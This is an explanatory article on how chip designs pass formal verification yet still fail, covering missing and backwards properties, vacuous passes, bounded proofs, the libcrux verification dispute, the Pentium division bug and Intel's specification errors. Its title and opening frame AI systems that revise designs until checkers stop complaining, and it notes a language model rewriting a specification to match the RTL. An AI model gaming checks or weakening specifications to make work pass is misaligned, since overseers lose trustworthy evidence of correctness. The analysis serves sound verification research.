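# AI-generated hardware that passes formal verification but is wrong: flawed and gamed specifications

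## How a chip design is specified and formally checked

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets a written specification. Chip makers use it alongside ordinary testing because a processor has far more possible behaviours than anyone could test, and because a fault in a finished chip is expensive to fix. The proof checks the design only against the specification. If the specification does not express what its writers intended, the proof can be sound and the chip can still fail its purpose. This problem is as old as the field, but it has drawn new attention now that AI systems also write chip designs and revise them until the checking tools stop reporting errors.

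### From requirements to silicon

Planners first describe in prose what the product has to do and set targets for power, performance and area (PPA). Architects then divide the chip into blocks, and engineers describe each block in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) code describes the circuit's registers, which hold data from one clock tick to the next, and the logic that computes each register's value after the next tick.

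A very small circuit will serve as the example from here on. An arbiter decides which of two devices may use something they share, such as a memory bus. The first device raises a signal r1 to request the bus and the second raises r2. The arbiter replies with two grants, g1 and g2, and its whole design fits in two equations:

- g1 = r1
- g2 = r2 and not r1

The first device gets the bus whenever it asks. The second gets it only when it asks and the first does not.

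A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other programs place the gates on the silicon and route the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing from which the factory makes its masks. Engineers call the delivery of that drawing tapeout. Fabrication then takes three to four months, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design software. Engineers then test the first chips on circuit boards, a stage known as post-silicon validation, and volume production begins if the chips work.

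Before tapeout, a chip exists only as files that engineers can edit. Afterwards, fixing a fault in the logic may require new masks and another manufacturing run, called a respin. A single advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Wong and colleagues, and the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of how engineers debug analogue circuits with AI help, gives a lower figure of upward of $5 to $7 million for repeating a tapeout, which can take up to two months. The figures probably differ because the price and number of masks vary greatly between manufacturing processes.

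Finding the fault is also harder once the chip exists. In a simulator an engineer can inspect any signal at any moment. *SynFuzz* (2025), a paper on errors that creep in during synthesis, contrasts this with the finished chip, where engineers can observe far less of what happens inside. And production may be well under way before anyone understands the problem. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) describes a chip for a particle detector whose memory had a timing fault. One possible remedy was to change the manufacturing process so that the transistors switched faster, but the foundry had already made nearly half of the planned wafers, and the team would probably have had to scrap them. (That was an electrical fault, of a kind that a proof about logic would not have caught. The economics are the same.)

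Faults often reach the manufactured chip. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey's executive summary, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports 320 participants on such projects and cautions against treating the results as evidence of cause. Logic errors remain a major reason for respins, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing and security.

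Companies therefore spend heavily on finding faults early. In the same survey, verification took about half of project time. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification accounts for 60 to 70% of development cost and schedule. It also cites a 2024 finding that chip projects at their peak employ a little over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers.

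### Simulation

Most of this work is still simulation. A simulator runs the RTL in software on chosen inputs, and a program called the testbench compares the outputs with the expected ones. The expected outputs often come from a reference model, which is a trusted description or simulator of what the design should do. Engineers write some of the inputs by hand and have a tool generate millions of random ones within limits they set, such as which addresses are legal.

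Simulation checks a sample of a design's behaviour. The arbiter's two signals have only four combinations, so simulation can cover them all. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all. Designs with registers are even harder to test fully, because their behaviour depends on what happened many cycles earlier. A long run without a mismatch is good evidence about the cases that ran and very similar ones, but a rare combination that nobody thought of and the random generator never produced remains untested.

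### Properties and proof

Formal verification checks every behaviour within its model of the design against a machine-readable specification. Engineers usually use "specification" to mean the whole written statement of what a design must do, most of it in English, with tables and diagrams. In formal verification, the word means only the machine-readable part that the tool checks.

That part consists largely of properties, which engineers also call assertions. A property is a formal statement that must hold in every run of the design. An obvious property for the arbiter is that the two devices never get the bus at the same time, since their data would collide. This property, P1, can be stated as "g1 and g2 are never both true." The arbiter has only four input cases, so a proof can list them all.

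| r1 | r2 | g1 = r1 | g2 = r2 and not r1 | Both grants true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | no |
| false | true | false | true | no |
| true | false | true | false | no |
| true | true | true | false | no |

P1 holds in every row of the table, so it holds for the design. Algebra also proves this without the table. Both grants could be true only if r1, r2 and "not r1" were all true, which is impossible because r1 cannot be both true and false.

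Verification tools work more like algebra than like a table that lists every case. They combine the design and the negation of the property into one logical formula and pass it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that none exist. YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog*, part of the manual for an open-source checker, describes an assertion as something the solver will try to make false. If the solver succeeds, the values it found are a counterexample that the engineer can replay to see what went wrong. If it establishes that no such values exist, the property is proved without checking 2^64 cases one at a time.

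A circuit with registers calls for model checking, which automatically searches the states a design can reach and either proves a property or returns a counterexample. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Joseph Sifakis in France, founded the method in 1981. *Turing Lecture*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes the counterexample as an execution that exposes the source of the problem. For a chip, this is a cycle-by-cycle record of signals from the start state to the violation.

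Formal checking is hard to scale because each extra register bit doubles the number of possible states. A block with 100 bits of registers can have up to 2^100 states, or about 10^30. Wong and colleagues note that formal tools run out of capacity on blocks that do arithmetic on wide data. In practice, engineers prove critical properties of selected blocks and rely on simulation for the chip as a whole.

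They can also settle for a bounded proof, which covers only a fixed number of clock cycles from the start state. YosysHQ's *Reference for .sby file format* gives 20 cycles as the checker's default. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds one each cycle, and the property is that it never reaches 100. A 20-cycle check finds no violation, even though the property fails at cycle 100.

To cover all depths, a tool needs a further argument. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026), which describes an AI pipeline for repairing RTL, uses k-induction. The tool first shows that the property holds for the first k cycles. It then shows that any k consecutive cycles that satisfy the property are followed by another that does. Together the two steps cover every cycle. The counter fails the second step, because a run of values from 80 to 99 satisfies the property but leads to 100, which violates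 it. The tool would then report the result as unknown, not as "proved". Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on evidence in AI-assisted chip design, argues that tools should report such outcomes separately to AI agents instead of reducing them all to a generic success flag.

Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs for the same inputs. Its main use is to catch errors introduced by the design software. For example, a synthesis program might build the arbiter's second grant as "neither r1 nor not-r2" because the gate library has a convenient gate of that shape. This looks different from the original expression, but both are true only when r1 is false and r2 is true. An equivalence checker can prove this kind of match for designs with millions of gates. Chip companies run one after synthesis, after each later transformation of the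 netlist and after every last-minute fix. The check doesn't detect errors in the RTL, because a netlist that reproduces them is still equivalent to it.

### What a proof is relative to

The arbiter needed no assumptions, which are formal statements about a design's inputs that the checker takes as true. Real designs need them because each block receives inputs from other blocks and only has to handle what those blocks can send. A cruder arbiter, with g1 = r1 and g2 = r2, violates P1 whenever both devices send requests at the same time. If we add the assumption that they never do, the checker will prove P1 for this arbiter too. The proof is valid, but whether the chip works depends on whether the devices actually avoid simultaneous requests.

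Every formal verification result has the form "under assumptions A, design D satisfies specification S." This means that A and D together imply S, so the specification allows anything the design can do under the assumptions. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on combining proof with learning, describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and outputs yes or no. It adds that a wrong model of the environment can cause the verifier to miss bugs. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) also has the environment written out to make the assumptions explicit.

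For the arbiter, A is empty, D is the two equations, and S is P1. In a bounded proof, S is the weaker claim that the property holds for the first 20 cycles. In an equivalence check, S is the other description of the circuit.

D also deserves some suspicion, because it is a model of the chip, not the chip itself. Paulson (2023), in *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, recalls how Gordon, a computer scientist at Cambridge, began in the 1980s to describe circuits as logical formulas and to state correctness as "implementation implies specification". Those formulas ignore gate delays, capacitance and overheating, which designers have to handle with other tools. They also give wrong results if a circuit connects power to ground, because the description of such a circuit contradicts itself. A contradiction implies anything, so the correctness formula is true even though the real device would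 melt. Within these limits, a successful proof still rules out a whole class of violations for the modelled design under the stated assumptions, according to *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026). Simulation cannot do this for a design of any significant size.

People tend to leave out a proof's assumptions when they describe its result. In the late 1980s Avra Cohn, also at Cambridge, worked on proofs about Viper, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the analysis of Viper's internal blocks had to assume that no operator reset the machine in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out never triggered. These conditions are explicit in the formal statement, as the "if" part of an implication. Promotional material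 for the chip claimed without qualification that it had been proved to conform to its specification.

### Processors: instruction set and microarchitecture

A processor's specification usually begins with the instruction set architecture, which defines the instructions available to software and the results they give. The microarchitecture is the internal machinery that carries them out, such as caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and branch predictors, which guess which way a program will go next. Two processors with very different microarchitectures can share an instruction set and run the same programs. Viper, though far simpler than a modern chip, shows how a proof can connect the two levels. Its top-level specification describes how each type of instruction changes memory and the registers visible to programs. One level down, each instruction is a sequence of events that also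 uses internal registers. Cohn proved that, for every type of instruction, this sequence has the effects specified at the top level on the parts of the machine that appear at both levels. The internal registers appear only at the lower level, so the top-level specification does not constrain what an instruction leaves in them.

### The question a proof leaves open

A specification is meant to describe what a chip's designers intend it to do. Cohn observed that logical reasoning cannot be applied directly to an intention, just as it cannot be applied directly to a physical chip. An architect can write the intention down in a formal language, but no proof can confirm that the formal version is faithful, because there is nothing formal to compare it with. Viper's top-level specification, for example, turned out to contain minor errors, which the team soon repaired.

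Such slips are easy to make because ordinary requirements can often be read in several ways. Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput" when changing a circuit, which could mean one transfer per cycle in steady running, an average rate under bursts of traffic, or a limit on delay when the receiver is slow. An engineer or an AI system has to pick one reading before a checker can run, and the checker then proves or refutes that reading. In the arbiter example, four rows of a table show that the design satisfies P1, but not whether P1 expresses what the people who wanted an arbiter meant.

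## How a design can pass every proof and still be wrong

Replacing both of the arbiter's equations with the constant "false" produces a circuit that ignores its inputs and never gives the bus to anyone, so it is useless as an arbiter. But it satisfies P1, since two grants that are never true are never both true, and a checker will prove this at once.

### What the phrase covers

A design is verified but wrong when it meets its formal specification but fails its intended purpose in some situation that comes up in actual use. The proof must be valid, meaning that assumptions A and design D together imply specification S.

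This leaves out several failures that might look the same to a customer. A manufacturing defect, such as a broken wire, spoils one chip, whereas a verified but wrong design fails on every copy. An unsound tool reports a proof where none exists, so the design may not meet its specification. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) claims to have found gaps of this sort in hax, a tool that translates programs written in Rust into a form suitable for proof. People also falsely call something proved when nobody ran the proof or somebody ran it on something else.

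If a chip is wrong despite a valid proof, at least one of three things has happened: S left out something people wanted, A did not hold somewhere the chip was used, or D behaved differently from the real device. The developers of mlkem-native, a C implementation of the ML-KEM standard for agreeing on secret keys, divide the risks in their own proofs similarly. The specification may differ from the intent, the model may differ from reality, and the proof itself may be untrustworthy. With untrustworthy proofs set aside, the problem has six sources.

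### Missing and mistaken properties

The arbiter that never grants anything passes because of a missing property, a requirement that people had but nobody wrote into the specification. The circuit is small enough that we can count the designs that satisfy P1. An arbiter without registers has four input cases and four possible output pairs for each, which makes 4^4 = 256 possible designs. P1 forbids one output pair in each case, so 3^4 = 81 designs satisfy it. Adding the property that a device gets a grant only if it requested one leaves 12 designs. These still include the arbiter that never grants anything, because it can't violate a rule that only forbids grants. Also requiring a grant whenever any device requests one rules it out and leaves two designs, which differ only in which device gets the grant when both request it.

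Real projects leave properties out on purpose, because full specifications take a lot of work. The proofs for the C code in mlkem-native cover memory safety, type safety and the absence of undefined behaviour (operations whose effect the C language does not define). Code could pass these proofs and still compute the wrong keys.

A mistaken property expresses something other than what the person who wrote it meant. Suppose an engineer wants to require that the second device gets the bus whenever it requests the bus and the first device does not, or "(r2 and not r1) implies g2". The engineer writes the implication backwards, as "g2 implies (r2 and not r1)", which only limits when the second device may have the bus. The original arbiter satisfies both versions, so the check passes and nobody notices the mistake. The arbiter that never grants anything also satisfies the backwards version.

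A mistaken property can also reject a good design. "Exactly one grant is true at all times" fails for the original arbiter when nobody asks. An engineer who trusts the property will change the second equation to g2 = not r1, and the proof will then succeed for a circuit that hands the bus to a device that did not request it. (Some real buses do this deliberately. On others it is a fault.)

Something similar has happened in verified software. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) looks back on nine years of HACL*, a cryptographic library with about 245,000 lines of verified source code, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux. Twice the team found errors in the mathematical specifications it had verified the code against, and had to change both the code and the proofs. The paper gives no details of the errors, but they are close to pure examples of code that was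 verified but wrong.

### Assumptions that exclude real inputs, and vacuous passes

The cruder arbiter from the previous section, which grants every request, passes its proof only under the assumption that the two devices never make requests at the same time. That assumption excludes the only one of the four input cases in which an arbiter must choose between the devices. If another team later attaches a device that can make requests at any time, the proof no longer applies to the machine.

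An assumption makes whoever supplies a block's inputs responsible for a condition that the block would otherwise have to check, and people can disagree about who has that responsibility. The blogger bshastry describes such a disagreement over a clause in the ML-KEM standard. In BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, one of the routines that load private keys used a hash stored in the key without recomputing it. On a strict reading of the clause, the routine had to make that check. On a permissive reading, callers had to either get the key from a trusted source or check it themselves. BoringSSL's maintainers chose the permissive reading in April 2026. bshastry considers it defensible because the library's public interface accepts a private key only as the seed from which the library regenerates it. Test tools and other libraries that build on BoringSSL's inner layer can still reach the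 routine, and they are then responsible for meeting the condition. In a formal specification, the strict reading would become a property, which the code would fail, while the permissive reading would become an assumption, under which the same code could pass.

Strong assumptions often produce vacuous passes, which are proofs that succeed because the situation the property describes never arises. For example, if we assume that two devices never both ask for the bus, every possible arbiter satisfies the property "if both devices ask, the first gets the bus", including one that favours the second device. This is because "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it always holds if X never happens. Assumptions that contradict each other make every property pass this way, because no situation satisfies them all.

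A property can also pass vacuously without a bad assumption, when the design itself prevents the situation the property covers. The arbiter that never grants anything passes "a device gets a grant only if it asked for one" even with no assumptions, because there are no grants for the property to restrict. Tools can flag many vacuous passes, and a later section describes how.

### Effects that the model omits

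The arbiter's equations relate inputs to outputs but don't include time. In a physical circuit, g1 is r1 carried along a wire, while g2 depends on r1 through a "not" gate and an "and" gate, each of which takes a moment to respond. If the first device requests the bus while the second has it, g1 turns on immediately and g2 turns off slightly later. Both grants are therefore true for a fraction of a nanosecond, even though P1 is proved.

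In most designs this is harmless, because registers read the grants only at the next clock tick, when the signals have settled. But if the grants directly connect the two devices to the same wires, both devices drive those wires for a moment. The model also leaves out power. Two arbiters with identical truth tables can use different amounts of energy, and no property written in terms of r1, r2, g1 and g2 can distinguish them.

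Leaving timing out of a specification matters most when the design handles secrets. Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024), in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust*, describe KyberSlash, a timing flaw in various implementations of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. It would have let an attacker recover the private key. A program with this flaw can return the right output every time, so a specification that covers only outputs cannot rule it out. Spectre, which a later section covers, is the best-known case of this kind in processors. In the documentation for Cryspen's *libcrux*, a cryptographic library in Rust, the developers warn that nobody has verified the compiled programs against side channels, although they try to write source code whose timing does not depend on secrets. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, adds that a clever compiler can undo this by producing code that branches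 on a secret. RustSec's *Advisories in category 'crypto-failure'*, a public list of flaws in Rust software, includes a July 2026 entry for a check in libcrux's AES-GCM encryption code that did not run in constant time.

### Proofs with a limited reach

A proof can be correct and still cover too little. A bounded proof covers only a limited number of clock cycles. *SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write English specifications for existing RTL. To test each specification, it had a model rebuild the circuit from the text alone, then checked whether the rebuilt circuit was equivalent to the original, with a depth limit of 10. One of the paper's examples is a counter that runs from 0 to 999 and then starts again.

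Suppose the rebuilt counter restarted after 499. Checking ten cycles from reset would not reveal the difference, though an induction step could. The paper does not state whether its passes extend beyond ten cycles, so "equivalent" could mean that the designs were shown to match for only ten cycles or for longer. It does list fixed-depth checking among the method's limitations.

Other proofs cover a component but not its connections to the rest of the system. An engineer can prove every relevant property of the arbiter, and a colleague can then swap its two request wires. The arbiter still works as specified, but the system favours the wrong device. According to Bhargavan, most of the errors users reported in HACL* came from about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connected the verified code to particular platforms. Typical examples were mistakes about the order in which a machine stores the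 bytes of a number.

Proofs can be extended to cover more of a system. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference software at the level of machine code, so the result does not depend on the compiler. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a small proof checker verified all of them. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of what the machine's instructions do. Those lines are only 0.4% of the length of the proof, but an error in them would affect everything built on them.

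### The libcrux dispute

A public dispute over software in 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree on what "verified" covers, and the same questions arise for chips. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, and Cryspen's business depends on verified code, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

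Nine of the thirteen faults were in code that no proof covered. One was a byte-order mistake that made libcrux give different results on different platforms and caused decryption failures in Signal's newest encryption. Another was a 32-bit message counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and so reused values that must never repeat. Two more were in the code that checks digital signatures under the ML-DSA standard. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that the checker should reject any signature containing a number at or above a limit, 130,994 in the smallest version of the standard. A programmer had doubled one constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. Cryspen corrected both signature faults in March 2026.

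The remaining four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* covers three of them, all in the part of the library that implements ML-KEM:

- The specification of decompression, a step that expands shortened numbers, rounded incorrectly. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor first. The specification added 1,664, which is half the divisor used in the neighbouring compression step. With one-bit values, it turned 0 into 832, where the standard gives 0.
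- The specification of encryption left out an inverse transform. ML-KEM converts polynomials into another form in which they are quick to multiply, and it has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification added the two forms together.
- A lemma, or intermediate step in a proof, stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. They range from 0 to 4,095.

(The post also claims that the faulty decompression formula disagrees with the standard on every input. This is too strong. For 11-bit values, both formulas turn 0 into 0.)

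The fourth error was in the ML-DSA specifications, where a definition that was supposed to multiply x by y multiplied x by itself. The proof system accepted several statements about that definition as axioms, without proof. These axioms described correct multiplication, so they contradicted the definition. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof built on them is unsound. But by its own account, the solver is given only the axioms, which describe what the processor really does, and not the faulty definition. The contradiction would affect only a proof that used the definition itself.

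Cryspen published its reply, by Bhargavan, on 12 February, a week after the first findings and shortly before Symbolic Software announced the four errors in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan argued that formal verification does not make a library free of bugs, that its guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust the compiler, the proof tools and the system libraries. libcrux was still a pre-release. Cryspen acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified code, one of them Bhargavan's own. Bhargavan also wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", which Symbolic Software took as a challenge.

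Some of the disagreement is about facts. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before it is merged. Symbolic Software found that the default settings accepted the slowest proofs without checking them, including the one with the false lemma, and that no automated job in the repository ever turned those checks on. Both accounts can be true if Bhargavan meant verification with the default settings. Symbolic Software also complained that Cryspen rejected its proposed fixes and then adopted them under the chief executive's name. In an advisory dated the same day as the reply, Cryspen (2026) did credit Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults. In its *Security Policy*, the company now promises an advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

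The nine faults in unverified code are cases of limited reach, because they lay outside the component that the proofs covered. Whether Cryspen also made a false claim depends on which of its texts a customer had read. Cryspen warned in the libcrux documentation that top-level interfaces to the HACL* code might be unverified, but in its marketing, as quoted by Symbolic Software (2026), it promised "the highest level of assurance".

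The other four are harder to place. The errors in decompression and encryption are mistaken properties, but the running code did both steps correctly, and nobody had completed the proofs that would have compared it with the specification. Neither error therefore produced a design that was verified but wrong. Those proofs would have failed and exposed the mistakes, and harm would have followed only if somebody had then "corrected" the code to match the specification. The multiplication error amounts to a set of contradictory assumptions and could have led to vacuous passes. The false lemma comes from none of the six sources. Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) listed serialization, the code that the lemma concerns, as formally verified, but the default build had never checked the lemma, so the claim of verification was false, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

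Bhargavan's sentence holds up if "verified code" means only the program that runs, because Symbolic Software reports no wrong output from running code in any of the four cases. It fails if the phrase also covers the specifications and proofs, as it does for Kobeissi. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

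### When nobody thought of the requirement

In all these cases, the design or the specification violated a text or a plain intention. Sometimes there is neither to violate. The original arbiter always gives priority to the first device, so if that device never stops requesting access, the second one waits forever. If nobody on the project wrote a requirement about waiting, or even thought about it, it isn't obvious that the arbiter is wrong.

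If a design is wrong only when it breaks a stated requirement, then the arbiter that never grants anything is correct for a customer who wrote down only P1. That is hard to accept, although the definition suits contracts because it lets a supplier know when the work is finished.

A more forgiving test is to ask whether the designers would have objected if they had seen the behaviour in advance. They would have rejected the useless arbiter, so it is wrong even though nobody mentioned it. The test works less well for the device that waits forever, because some teams would accept the wait as part of what priority means and others would be alarmed. The test is also unreliable after an accident, when everyone is likely to believe they would have objected.

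Any test of a design must get the designer's intention from somewhere other than the design. Chang and colleagues derive their specifications from the RTL, which is useful for documenting old circuits but cannot show that a circuit is wrong. In their example of a counter, the language model first described the reset as asynchronous, so it would act immediately instead of at the next clock tick. When the check found that this did not match the RTL, the model changed the description. The change was correct if the RTL was, but if the designer had wanted an asynchronous reset, it would have removed the only statement of that intention.

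The definition used here refers to a design's purpose because a purpose can settle questions nobody has asked. People build an arbiter so that devices can share a bus, and a circuit that never grants the bus defeats that purpose whether or not anyone foresaw it. Similarly, people who run several programs on one processor want each program's secrets kept from the others, even if they have never considered that timing could reveal them. But knowing the purpose does not always settle whether a design is wrong. An occasional long wait may not matter if the second device is a printer on a lightly used bus, but it makes the arbiter wrong if that device is a smoke alarm. If the designers sell the arbiter as a general-purpose part without knowing what customers will attach to it, there may be no answer until somebody decides which devices may wait and for how long.

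## What processor errata show about checking and specification

Processor makers publish lists of known flaws in chips they have already sold. These lists are the largest public record of hardware that passed its maker's checks and was still wrong. Most entries describe a chip that departs from its specification rather than an error in the specification itself.

### What an erratum records

An erratum is a flaw in a released chip that its maker has documented. In the July 2026 update for its Core Series 3 processors, Intel (2026) defines errata as design defects or errors that may make the processor deviate from published specifications. Intel lists problems with the documents separately. A specification change modifies what the published specification requires, a clarification explains a requirement in more detail, and a documentation change corrects a typo, error or omission.

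An erratum is usually evidence that the chip was not fully checked against its specification, since a full check would have exposed the mismatch. A specification change can be evidence that the chip met its specification but the specification was wrong.

The July update lists 37 errata. Nine concern USB, and eight concern counters or logs that miscount the events engineers use to tune performance. One of these eight makes software "observe counts that are two times the actual value", and Intel suggests dividing by two. An entry added in July describes a hang that can occur when several cores wake at once, because "the internal P-core voltage ramp rate may be insufficient". That fault is electrical, so a proof about the RTL could not have revealed it.

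Intel's update lists no specification changes, clarifications or documentation changes. The documents may still have had faults, because Intel removes such entries once it has corrected the manuals, while errata stay on the list for the life of the product. A count of entries will therefore show many chip faults and hardly any specification faults. The update itself contains an error, since the title of its fourth erratum states that the hardware does not perform a certain check and the description states that it does. Intel also allows for resolving some mismatches by changing the specification instead of the chip.

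*Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing*, an MIT lecture (Yan, 2025), describes a flaw that Intel refused to call an erratum. An operating system uses the SYSRET instruction to hand control back to an ordinary program. The processor gives up its special privileges and jumps to an address in the program, but Intel and AMD specified these steps in different orders. If the address is invalid, an AMD chip reports the error after giving up its privileges, while an Intel chip reports it while it still has them. On Intel machines, this let ordinary programs take control of several operating systems.

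Intel maintained that the chip behaved as its manual described. Yan concludes that the specification was incorrect. One could also blame the operating systems' developers, who relied on a condition that Intel had never promised, as users of BoringSSL's inner layer might also do. Either way, one could have proved that the chip matched Intel's manual, and the flaw would have remained.

### The Pentium division bug

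The best-known erratum is in the Pentium, which Intel released in 1993. Its predecessor, the 486, computed one bit of a quotient per step. The Pentium computed two, using SRT division, which is named after its inventors, Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher.

SRT resembles long division in base 4, except that each digit of the quotient can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. At each step the circuit has a remainder p and a divisor d. It looks up a digit q in a table, using only the leading bits of p and d, then subtracts q × d from p and multiplies the result by 4 for the next step. The digit doesn't have to be exact, because later digits can make up a difference of up to 2/3 (the sum of 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + ...). The method therefore works as long as p/d − q lies between −2/3 and 2/3. If p/d is 2.6, for example, 2 is an acceptable digit because it leaves a difference of 0.6, but 0 is not, because it leaves 2.6.

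Five of the table's 2,048 cells contained 0 where they should have contained 2. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, December 1994) describes a simple test. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835, but a faulty Pentium gave 4,195,579, with no warning to the user.

About one in nine billion divisions with random inputs gave a wrong result, so random testing was unlikely to find the flaw. But real inputs are not random, and ordinary rounding errors can produce divisors slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27. For those divisors, Tim Coe, an engineer who designed floating-point circuits, estimated an error rate of one in 200,000. Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold both Pentium computers and competing processors, estimated once in 24 days. Gwennap found Intel's interval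 reasonable, if a little long, and IBM's indefensible, because IBM had assumed thousands of new divisions per second for 15 minutes a day. But an engineer running large simulations could expect an error every few months.

Intel's testers had found the flaw by June 1994. According to Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), the company quietly corrected the design and took the view that "This doesn't even qualify as an errata". In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, traced wrong results in a study of prime numbers to the processor and wrote to magazines and colleagues. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace them for everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

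Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving five entries out of the table. Shirriff reconstructed the table from the transistor pattern in photographs of the chip and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect. Shirriff instead attributes the omissions to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

If a script dropped entries from a correct table, an equivalence check between the table and the circuit would have caught the error. If the table's definition was wrong, the same check would have passed because the circuit matched the definition. The designers would have needed to prove that division with this table gives the quotient that the arithmetic standard requires. On both accounts, the bug is an erratum relative to the published specification. On Shirriff's account, the circuit also correctly implemented a faulty internal specification.

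### Intel's turn to proof

*Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), a blog post for the design software company Cadence, recounts that Intel's management responded to the bug with "don't ever let this happen again". Intel started proving properties of its floating-point circuits in 1996, first in a research project on the Pentium Pro. The Pentium 4, launched in 2000, was the first Intel processor whose own development team used formal verification on a large scale.

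Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (2001) reports that the team maintained more than 10,000 proofs and used them to find over 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs recorded before tapeout. Bentley believed that about 20 of the bugs found by proof would have escaped every other check before manufacture, and two could have led to another recall. One of those two was in multiplication and affected about one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of inputs. A processor doing a billion random multiplications a second would take about 16,000 years, on average, to encounter it. Before tapeout, Intel's several thousand computers had simulated about 238 billion clock cycles of the whole design and its parts, which a 1 GHz chip would run in four minutes.

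Intel took formal verification furthest with the Core i7. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how it became the main check on the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out computations. The cluster implements over 2,700 microinstructions, the small internal steps that make up each instruction. For each microinstruction, the team proved that, under stated assumptions, the circuit produces the result given by a formal specification for the same inputs. They kept some simulation for early and difficult cases but dropped the usual random tests aimed at covering every scenario. The work took about twenty person-years.

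Three bugs still reached the first silicon, the fewest for any cluster of the chip, and Intel fixed them before volume production. Tests of the whole chip caught two more before tapeout that the proofs should have found. Kaivola and colleagues traced two of the five misses to proofs that nobody had finished in time. The other three came from incorrect formal specifications:

- The specification of one type of store operation treated a certain error signal as a "don't care", meaning that any value was acceptable. The circuit sent the signal when it should not have.
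- The cluster correctly followed an internal protocol for exchanging information with the memory circuits, but the protocol itself led the processor to report the wrong type of fault to software.
- The design was supposed to change how it set a flag, but both the RTL and the formal specification had inherited the old behaviour from an earlier project. They agreed with each other and were both wrong.

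In these documented cases, one of the most experienced formal verification teams in the industry verified hardware that was wrong. Five misses are too few to support a general ratio, but they suggest that once a team can prove nearly everything it specifies, a larger share of the remaining bugs will come from the specifications.

The protocol bug also shows why errata are hard to classify from outside. If it had reached customers, Intel would have had to list it as an erratum, because the chip reported a different fault from the one in the manual. A reader would have taken it for a gap in checking, but the team had checked the cluster, using a specification that was wrong.

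"Don't care" cases, where Intel's published architecture leaves a result undefined, were a persistent difficulty. Existing software may depend on what earlier chips did in these cases, so a new chip has to do the same, which makes the real requirement stricter than the written one. The team also had trouble with internal operations that had no counterpart in the manuals and often little precise documentation. Kaivola and colleagues thought that automatically comparing the formal specifications with the simulator's reference model would probably have exposed at least two of the three specification errors.

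Bentley's figures from a statistical study of Pentium 4 bugs give a rough idea of how common such problems are before a chip is released. Miscommunication, such as architects not making their expectations clear to designers, caused 11.4% of the bugs. Poor documentation caused 4.4%, features that the architects defined late caused 2.8%, and incorrect assertions in the RTL caused another 2.8%. Together these account for about a fifth of the bugs. The categories are loose, and some of the miscommunication was between designers and did not involve a written specification. Even so, the share is not negligible, and errata lists would not reveal it.

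### Patterns in the published lists

*RemembERR* (2022), a database built by researchers at ETH Zürich, collects the errata that Intel and AMD published for their main processor lines between 2008 and 2022. The researchers started with 2,563 entries, many of which described the same flaw in different documents or twice in one document. They removed the duplicates by comparing titles and reading the doubtful cases by hand. This left 743 distinct errata from 2,057 Intel entries and 385 from 506 AMD entries, or 1,128 in all.

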